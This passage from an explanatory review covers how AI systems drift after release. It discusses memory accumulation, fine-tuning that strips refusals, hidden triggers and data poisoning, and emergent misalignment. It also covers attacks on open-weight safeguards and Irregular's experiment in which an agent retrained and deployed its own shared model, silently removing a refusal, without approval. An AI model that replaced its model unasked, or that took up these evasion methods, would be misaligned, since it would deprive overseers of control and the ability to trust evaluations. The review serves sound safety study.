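A test with an empty memory measures how an assistant behaves in a new user's first session. Even if it is accurate for that session, it may be a poor guide to how the same person's assistant behaves six months later. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models invented histories of past actions and customer feedback. In more than 60% of cases, several of the models then chose actions that had earned good ratings before but harmed the user or the business. With no memory, none of the seven gave an unsafe answer.

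Testers can fill the memory before testing, but invented memories tend to be small and tidy. The sets in PersistBench contain 4 to 16 statements, which language models wrote and people checked. *MemEvoBench* (2026) comes closer to real use by adding each of the agent's own responses to its memory, sometimes with simulated users who reward risky shortcuts. But it runs for only three rounds, and the refund problem took about sixty to appear.

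Making the invented memory larger wouldn't fully solve this, according to *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about how goals might spread through memory. In real use, a note influences what the agent does, and the agent writes its next note about the consequences. Notes that keep proving useful, or that encourage their own reuse, are more likely to survive. After months, the stored notes are the result of many rounds of this selection, which testers can't reproduce by writing a list of the same length.

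Stored text is only input to an unchanged model, so testers could supply it themselves, but they don't know in advance which memories months of use will produce. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose generating them in sandboxes that simulate long use. Copying real users' memories would be more direct, but it is possible only after release and would sacrifice some privacy.

### Reading, editing and deleting

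Stored text is easier to repair than changed weights, as Barez pointed out. People can search it for dangerous material, correct a false entry, or restore the original system by deleting the whole store. Redwood Research suggests several ways to use this advantage, such as clearing memories periodically, keeping separate stores so that a bad entry can't reach every copy, and using a monitor that has no access to the memories of the agent it watches.

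Reading an agent's memory won't always reveal a problem, though. Few reviewers would have objected to the advice that led Zhao's agent to put a lit candle in a cabinet, because no single item was at fault. Deleting an entry may also fail to remove its effects. Chen and colleagues cite an agent that had turned malicious records into a skill, and the behaviour survived after the records were gone. An operator who wants to reverse a change therefore needs to know where each entry is and what the agent derived from it. Developers also may not always store memory as text, since Redwood Research warns that a form people can't read might work better.

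Even so, an operator can test individual memory entries in a way that is hard to do with weights. After an unsafe answer, the operator can remove one entry, repeat the request several times, and see whether the behaviour stops. If it does, the operator has found something to fix. If the behaviour persists even with the memory empty, the cause is elsewhere in the system.

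## Fine-tuning by customers

Stored notes don't change a model's weights, but fine-tuning does. A fine-tuning service trains a finished model further on a customer's examples and gives the customer access to the resulting copy. The provider's published safety results describe the model before this additional training.

### What the customer and the provider control

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads prompts paired with good answers, and training makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes, the customer supplies a grader that scores answers. The platform samples several answers to each prompt and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. If the grader does not measure safety, the reward does nothing to preserve it. Customers use these services to shorten their prompts, to train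 on private data, or to make a small, cheap model good at one task.

The provider keeps the weights on its own servers and decides which models and training settings to offer. It can also inspect the data and test the result. Microsoft's Azure service screens uploaded examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much harmful content. It then tests the tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

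OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The models listed for supervised fine-tuning all belong to the GPT-4.1 family of April 2025, so outsiders can't use this service to study OpenAI's newest models.

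### The first results on refusals

The basic finding comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023), which tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received the worst rating.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
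|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples promoting obedience, with no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

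The last two rows matter most for ordinary customers, who don't want to remove safeguards. The damage in those rows was smaller and varied by subject. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories.

Later work shows that harmless data doesn't always have this effect. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples, and its average harm rating barely changed, from 1.18 to 1.13. With 100 Alpaca examples selected as statistical outliers, the rating rose to 3.47, almost as high as the 3.55 produced by openly harmful data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) states that just 100 harmless samples can severely degrade safety, which is true of samples like these outliers but shouldn't be expected of any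 100.

The loss of safety from harmless fine-tuning also depends on the base model, so a customer can't look up a general figure for it. In a 2024 experiment, training on dialogue summaries raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 1.8% to 2.0% in Google's Gemma-1.1-7B.

The loss of safety is also difficult to measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines 150 tuned checkpoints to test whether safety scores stay consistent when testers sample new answers or when training uses another random seed or runs longer. As the title indicates, they often don't, so one test of one copy is weak evidence about a second copy made from the same data.

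### Safety in the first few tokens

Refusals may be fragile because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a compliant opening multiplied by the probability of harmful text after that opening. Suppose these are 0.01 and 0.9, so the product is 0.009 and the model looks safe. If fine-tuning raises the first probability to 0.9 and doesn't change the second, the product becomes 0.81.

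Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions. The base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". On harmful answers, the two models' predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than later on. Fine-tuning the chat model on 100 harmful examples also changed its predictions most at the early tokens. Its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

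The team then trained Llama to return to a refusal after starting a harmful response. The success rate of an attack on the opening tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The new model also lost less safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe, so depth can't be the whole explanation.

These measurements come from models with seven billion weights released in 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

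### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a tuned model often keeps its old knowledge but stops applying it to the old task. The paper distinguishes knowledge from "task alignment", the ability to use that knowledge as a task requires.

To test whether a model keeps facts it seems to forget during fine-tuning, researchers trained a small model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. After that, they retrained it on questions about half of the first group and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy on that half returned to nearly 100%, and it reached 96% when the retraining started from the end of the second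 training run. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts.

The safety experiment is less conclusive. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten obedience examples cut its safety score on AdvBench from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning it on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. Zheng and colleagues interpret the recovery as evidence that the original safety training had survived. But the base Llama model, which had no safety training, became almost as safe once its answers began with an apology. The ten refusals might therefore only have taught the chat model to open with an apology again. Distinguishing between these explanations would take harder tests than AdvBench, such as attacks on the opening tokens.

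### Unusual examples and too much training

The outliers that Guan and colleagues selected partly support the account based on first tokens. More than 90% of the examples their first method selected had very short answers. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens made the model especially harmful, as one would expect if such data concentrates the change at the start of an answer. It also made the model less useful, because the model replied to everything in a word or two. But when the team corrected for length, training on the selected examples did even more damage. Something besides brevity makes these examples harmful, and the experiments don't identify it.

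In the 2023 experiments, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, but extra passes through the data didn't always do so. It is therefore doubtful that overtraining explains lost refusals in general. There is better evidence that it explains a different failure, in which the model keeps its refusals but changes in other ways.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes and did not warn the user about them. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code, but the tuned model gave them to 20% of these questions. These answers included recommendations of illegal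 acts, praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. For the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the share was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Three control experiments narrowed down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned.
- Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests.
- Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class.

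The third control is the most informative, because the code was identical and only the apparent intention behind it differed.

The 20% figure depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team picked its eight questions afterwards because they had produced interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Even 6% would be a serious change in a product that previously gave no such answers.

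The insecure-code models usually continued to refuse openly harmful requests, so a customer who retested the coding task and the refusals could have found nothing wrong. Some versions misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger word, so even a broad retest could miss the problem.

### Competing causes and partial remedies

Several teams have found patterns of activity inside the network that accompany emergent misalignment. For example, training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active on unrelated questions. Suppressing such patterns substantially reduces the misalignment, which is good evidence that they help to cause it. Other researchers emphasise the intent implied by the data, or the training process itself. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) conclude that what causes emergent misalignment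 remains an open question, because each explanation rests on different models, data and tests.

Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a base model that had no safety training, so the effect doesn't require such training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. If that holds up, a provider could use the model's activity before fine-tuning to choose which questions to retest.

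Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it consistently. Both have more than 200 billion weights. Misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In five of seven affected runs, stopping training early prevented detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

Betley and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, whose coding skill kept improving as its misalignment grew. Early stopping seems worth trying, but the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 out of 40, so finding it means testing several checkpoints in each job. "Safe" meant only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code. Under adversarial prompts, an early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully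 trained version.

Other remedies have the same weakness. Inoculation prompting, which alters the training data to suppress an unwanted trait, reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back. Domingues and colleagues report that some interventions produce models that pass standard evaluations but misbehave in particular contexts.

A single score can also hide which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have quite different rates of each behaviour. A customer whose product gives medical advice would care which behaviours had worsened.

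### Defences during training

The simplest defence is to mix refusals into the customer's data. In the 2023 experiments, adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, the case that most resembles ordinary use, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 safety examples lowered it to 21.8%, reversing well under half of that increase, and adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. Mixing takes little effort, and a provider could make it compulsory, but it targets refusals, which emergent misalignment doesn't change.

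A provider can instead restrict how far training moves the model. Qi, Panda and colleagues did this for the first five tokens of each answer by multiplying the usual training gradient at each token by

w = 2σ(β(log p₀ − log p))

where p₀ and p are the original and current probabilities of the training token, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strictness. At the start p equals p₀, so w is 1 and training proceeds normally. Once a token has become ten times as probable as it was, w drops to 0.02 if β is 2, the value for tokens two to five, and training at that position almost stops. For later tokens β is 0.1 and w is still 0.89.

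| Data used to train Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers, ordinary → constrained | Task score, ordinary → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% → 4.6% | Not applicable |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% → 3.2% | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% → 2.0% | 41.7 → 37.4 |

Constraining the first tokens of answers during fine-tuning preserves far more of a model's safety behavior than mixing does. It also keeps most of the gain from fine-tuning, though in mathematics it removed about a quarter. The results are the best evidence that the first tokens matter causally. However, the method protects the openings of answers, so it is unclear whether it would prevent emergent misalignment, in which harmful content appears in replies to innocent questions that a model has no reason to refuse.

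Freezing the lower layers is a cruder restriction. With the bottom six layers frozen, the ten obedience examples broke Llama's safeguards in 1.15% of tests, compared with 99.8% when all layers could change. With three layers frozen, the figure was still 79.6%. Zheng and colleagues present this result as evidence of spurious forgetting and explicitly don't offer freezing as a defence against attacks. Freezing six layers also improved the model's scores on a series of instruction tasks from 47.4 to 51.9, but reduced its success rate from 62.5% to 51.5% when it had to learn new facts.

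### Screening data and testing the copy

Screening works best on openly harmful data, but even then OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 21 of the 100 harmful answers in the 2023 experiments. GPT-4 flagged all of them when asked to judge them. Neither flagged any of the ten obedience examples. Inspecting customers' data also reduces their privacy somewhat.

Better classifiers won't help if each training example looks harmless on its own. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) lists further attacks that hide harmful training in innocent-looking examples.

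Testing the tuned copy avoids having to predict how the training data will affect the model. It also catches accidental damage if the tests cover the affected behaviour. A deliberate attacker can still defeat it. In the 2023 experiments, one tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on the standard test and 63.3% when the prompts included a secret trigger.

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) tests an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. At its best, the agent caught 56.2% of malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent ones. If 100 jobs in 100,000 were malicious, it would catch about 56 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm could therefore justify a closer inspection, but hardly a ban on the customer. Subtle damage from innocent fine-tuning remained difficult to detect.

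### What the published evaluation still covers

A base model's published safety results are useful as a baseline, but each finding needs new evidence before anyone applies it to a customer's fine-tuned copy. This is true even when the customer is honest, the data is harmless and the model passes the customer's own tests, since those tests usually cover the task the training was meant to improve.

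A reasonable retest would give the base model and the fine-tuned copy the same system prompt and questions, and sample several answers to each question. The questions would include subjects far from the training data. Comparing the copy with a second one trained on the same prompts but with sound answers, as Domingues and colleagues do, helps separate the effect of the answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Few customers could afford to repeat the developer's full original evaluation, and the provider may be the only one with access to the tests that were kept private.

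Customers who find a problem in a tuned model may not be able to fix it by retraining. After 6 January 2027, customers of OpenAI's self-serve platform will be able to keep using their tuned models but not train replacements there. A customer who then discovers weakened refusals will have to add a filter, change the system prompt or go back to an untuned model.

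## Open weights and agents that retrain their own model

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the control that a provider keeps when it fine-tunes a model for a customer. Anyone can download the weights, change them and run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it, install an update or impose a content filter. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report that nobody can then withdraw all existing copies.

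### A claim about a budget

Someone who wants to misuse an open model has no reason to leave it as the developer tested it, so the developer needs evidence about the versions other people could make. Let θ be the published weights and B a budget of data, compute and skill. The claim to test is that the modified model a(θ) stays within its safety limits for every modification a that someone with budget B could carry out. The claim must specify B because an attacker with unlimited resources could train a dangerous model from scratch.

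Makers of safes already specify the kind of attack a safe can withstand. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

Studies of open-weight models vary widely in the resources they assume an attacker has. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers who fine-tune a model for hundreds of steps. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) considers an attacker with millions of dollars to spend.

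| Study | Data | Compute | Skill and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Text on hazardous subjects, including some not used to build the defence | Hundreds of steps, far below the cost of pre-training | Fine-tuning with varied settings |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 24,453 documents, or 305 million tokens over two passes | About 10,000 steps, taking 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips | Fine-tuning of all the weights or of an adapter |
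| Wallace and colleagues | Public and in-house biology data, plus security challenges | A seven-figure sum in dollars | OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software |

The number of training steps is a poor measure of how hard an attack is. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps already has the necessary hardware, code and expertise, and can easily run several thousand more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data. The documents in their own attack are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, yet they come from a research project whose datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

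### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training is meant to produce weights whose safeguards an attacker can't easily fine-tune away. Tamirisa and colleagues call their method TAR, for tampering attack resistance. It has four steps, and the last three repeat many times.

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by scrambling its internal representation of hazardous text.
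2. The training program simulates several attacks, each of which fine-tunes the current model.
3. It measures how unsafe each attacked version has become.
4. It adjusts the original weights in the direction that would have made the attacked versions safer.

The objective is to find the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The first term averages a safety loss, L_TR, over the simulated attacks, using hazardous examples, D_TR. The second protects ordinary skills by combining the model's prediction error on harmless text, D_retain, with a penalty for changing the model's internal activity on that text. The two λ values set the balance between the terms. Without the second term, training could succeed by producing a safe but useless model that outputs noise.

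A one-weight model shows what the first term does. Suppose the model is harmless when its weight w is 0 or below, and its safety loss is w² when w is positive. Each step of an attack moves w halfway towards 1. From w = 0, a one-step attack reaches 0.5, where the gradient of the loss is 1. With a step size of 0.2, the defender applies that gradient to the original weight and moves it to −0.2. The same attack now reaches only 0.4. If the defender repeats this update until w is −1, the attack ends at 0 and the model remains harmless. But a second attack step takes w back to 0.5, so in this toy case the protection covers only the one-step attack that the defender simulated.

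The choice of safety loss matters a great deal in practice. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, it learned to make the error spike during the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Rewarding uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions eventually worked throughout the simulated attack.

The team tested TAR against as many as 26 attacks. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for more dangerous material. TAR resisted tampering far better than 12 other safeguards that had a similar effect on general ability.

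### Repeating the attacks

Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which tries to replace a model's representation of harmful questions and answers with random noise. They used the official checkpoints and, in the first experiments, the original teams' code. They mostly used the kinds of attack that each team had claimed its defence could resist.

The original RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order, and shuffling them was enough to change the result. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times in random orders, the worst run at two of the three learning rates left the defended model almost as harmful as an ordinary Llama.

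TAR failed in the same way. Its checkpoint started at about 25% on the biology questions, the score expected from guessing. The original paper reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. When each attack was run five times, the best result for all three exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The published figures were genuine, since they fell within the range of the new runs, but an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

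Other small changes mattered too:

- Replacing the custom training software with a widely used package made attacks on both defences more reliable.
- A different learning-rate schedule turned an attack on TAR that sometimes failed into one that consistently worked.
- Putting the test questions in Llama's usual chat format, and reading the whole answer, raised an earlier TAR checkpoint from about 25% to above 45% without any change to its weights.

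A later TAR checkpoint no longer had the third weakness, but it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

The most telling experiments trained models on data unrelated to the forbidden subject, which can't restore knowledge that a model has truly lost. TAR's model largely recovered its score after training on data that the method was supposed to leave alone, and 100 selected harmless examples largely undid RepNoise, so both methods had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it. TAR seemed to work partly by making the attacker's first training steps unstable, but an attacker who finds the right settings can avoid that instability.

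Qi and colleagues also object to averaging over attacks. The version of the TAR paper they examined covers 28 attacks, 20 of them variations on fine-tuning with one dataset. Two attacks that train a small adapter get past the defence. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 60%, the average would be only 27.5%, even though any attacker could choose one of the two that reach 60%.

They ask future teams to say exactly which modifications a defence is meant to survive, design attacks against that particular defence, and repeat the attacks with different random seeds. They also want teams to report the worst case and measure side effects on useful abilities. They think a defence that only prevents accidental damage would still be worth having, provided its makers claim no more than that.

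Later work supports the criticism. According to *TamperBench*, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used simple, well-known attacks without fine-tuning and raised success rates against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The defences rested on the assumption that an attacker must teach the model something harmful, but much of the harmful knowledge was already there.

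### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep hazardous biological knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. A program first searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model generated from texts on hazardous biology. Most documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass immediately. A small classifier then checks the rest and rejects those that appear to contain the targeted knowledge. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

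The team trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8.4% of those in the main training stage. For a second version, they used the classifier only in the final stage, where it removed about 5% of documents.

A test-taker who always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that test and showed no apparent loss of ability in other subjects.

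Fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed didn't undo its effect. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. They also passed the check that TAR and RepNoise had failed. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't increase their hazardous knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

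This is much better evidence of missing knowledge than a low test score, but it has limits. The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the model's original training, so an attacker with more resources could train the model much further. The models were small, and the same people built the defence and designed the attacks. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might extract more knowledge. One of their own attacks, which altered the model's internal activity while it answered, was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions.

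Filtering also can't stop a model from using what it reads. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the context window, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. For an agent that can search the web, the filter protects only when the information is hard to find, and a model that keeps learning in use might acquire the missing material without an attacker.

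Filtering also works better against some kinds of harm than others. Models trained without toxic text don't reliably resist attempts to make them toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is better suited to precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, than to general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. If so, it could keep some virology knowledge out of a model but couldn't guarantee that the model is honest.

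The amount of skill an attacker needs is changing faster than the other requirements. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* discusses Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences whose developers left some viral data out of its training. Researchers later restored part of the missing capability by fine-tuning. This work used to require experience in computational biology, but coding assistants are lowering that requirement. GovAI concludes that leaving data out slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

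### Attacking one's own model before release

A developer can also estimate the worst case by creating a dangerous version of its own model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They pointed out that earlier open releases had reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, which describes only the version the developer publishes.

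They simulated an attacker who has technical expertise, strong reinforcement-learning tools and specialist data, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They made one version that almost never refused and kept its general abilities. They then trained for skill in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using practice hacking challenges.

Refusals can make a model's test scores misleading. On the long-form questions of one biology test, the published model scored zero because it declined to answer. After the hostile fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, it stayed below the experts even with extra training on that task.

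The first of two questions in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model fell short in both fields tested. It did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the threshold. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three.

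The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. In outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI hadn't given the competing models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

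OpenAI had filtered hazardous text from the model's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Its o4-mini model, which hadn't had the same reduction, did about as well on the biology tests once OpenAI had trained it not to refuse, so halving the biology text apparently made little difference. That is compatible with the *Deep Ignorance* results, because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

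Of the three responses, worst-case testing most directly answers the question about budgets, but it still relies on the assumption that what a budget can buy will stay fixed. The published weights don't change, but the same money buys more compute, better data and more capable assistants every year, so an estimate made in August 2025 gradually becomes too low. The comparison with other open models also becomes outdated, in the opposite direction, because stronger models reduce the additional harm from an old release. A developer can repeat the test later but can't take the model back if the result is bad.

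### Compression for ordinary use

Most people who alter an open model don't want to make it dangerous. One of the most common alterations is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest available value.

Suppose a model refuses a request when two weights add up to at least 0.7. The weights are 0.36 and 0.37, which total 0.73, so it refuses. If the model is then compressed into a format that allows only multiples of 0.25, both weights round to 0.25, the total falls to 0.5, and the model complies. Real refusals depend on many weights, whose rounding errors often cancel, so ordinary compression usually does much less damage.

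Many different full-precision models round to the same compressed one, so a good score before compression can't guarantee a good score afterwards. In an extreme case, Gloaguen and colleagues rounded a sabotaged Llama model to 4 bits, and the advertisements planted in it began to appear in its output. A publisher that expects people to run a 4-bit version can test that version too, but users who compress a model themselves need to repeat the safety tests on the result.

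### An agent that replaced its own model

In all these cases, a person decides to change the model. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published on 16 September 2026, describes a controlled experiment in which an AI agent made that decision during routine maintenance.

The researchers used one open-weights model for two jobs. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that translated plain-language requests into "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented. Both copies loaded from the same checkpoint. The model had never encountered kelp, so the application initially got every test query wrong.

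The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, some evaluation tools, the model's weights, training software and the controls for deploying a new model. It identified the shared model as the cause of the errors, fine-tuned it and deployed the result. The application and every later instance of the agent then ran on the new model.

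Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning their own model when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or files suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole process.

Irregular also showed that such an update could remove a refusal the model had learned. In another demonstration, the updated model learned sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. Because the application and the agents shared one model, both changes affected everything that ran on it. An application team might test the repaired translations and find them excellent even though the company's coding agents had lost a safeguard that was outside the team's responsibility.

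The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in real companies. The researchers chose a task that the model was bound to fail and gave the agent access to everything it needed for retraining. Fine-tuning is a sensible way to teach a model an unfamiliar language, so there was nothing sinister in the agent's choice. A human engineer might well have suggested it too, but would presumably have asked before replacing a model that other teams used.

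Agents may not always need conventional training tools. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) describes experiments in which a language model edits its own weights and repairs a damaged copy of itself.

Irregular recommends that organisations separately control whether an agent may modify a model and who evaluates and approves the result before it goes into service. An operator could, for example, let the agent train a candidate model but withhold permission to install it. Organisations that host their own models can also compare the file in service with the file they tested, which customers of a closed provider cannot do. A mismatch would reveal the replacement even if the agent's maintenance report described only a successful repair.

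## Whether goals change as well as safeguards

The agent in Irregular's experiment replaced its own model, but it did so to make the repair the researchers had requested. In most experiments on change after release, the system likewise keeps doing what someone asks, and researchers measure whether it has lost a trained restraint, such as refusing to write malware. A system whose goal had changed would steer consistently, in different situations, towards an outcome that its developer, operator and user hadn't chosen. "Goal" here refers only to that pattern of behaviour.

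An agent that has lost its refusals does harm when somebody makes a harmful request, whereas one with a new goal could do harm during a harmless task and might hide the change to serve that goal. Zhao's agents became less cautious as they gathered memories, but they were still carrying out other people's requests. Emergent misalignment is closer to a change of goal, because the harmful answers concern subjects far from the training data. But a model that gives such answers to some questions some of the time isn't evidently pursuing a goal.

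### New beliefs with unchanged values

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) argues from three premises that a system's behavior could change a great deal without any change in its values.

1. What an agent does depends on its beliefs as well as its values.
2. An agent with lasting memory will store new beliefs, because that makes it more useful.
3. Some beliefs determine what the agent's values apply to.

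If an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, it might treat an instruction to delete an old AI agent as a request to harm a person. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from.

How a model applies a value could change even if the value itself stayed fixed. A careful designer might be able to keep it fixed, since a value isn't a claim about the world that evidence could refute. But in a language model, values and beliefs share the same weights and text, and nobody knows how to separate them cleanly. Herd also expects that it will be hard to block the beliefs that shift alignment without blocking useful ones.

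The premises are plausible, but how often a belief would have such a large effect is conjecture. Herd's evidence consisted of anecdotes, such as reports of ChatGPT conversations in which a persona called Nova claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. He hadn't checked these reports. He proposed testing agents with memory in simple text-based worlds.

### Training signals that the developer didn't choose

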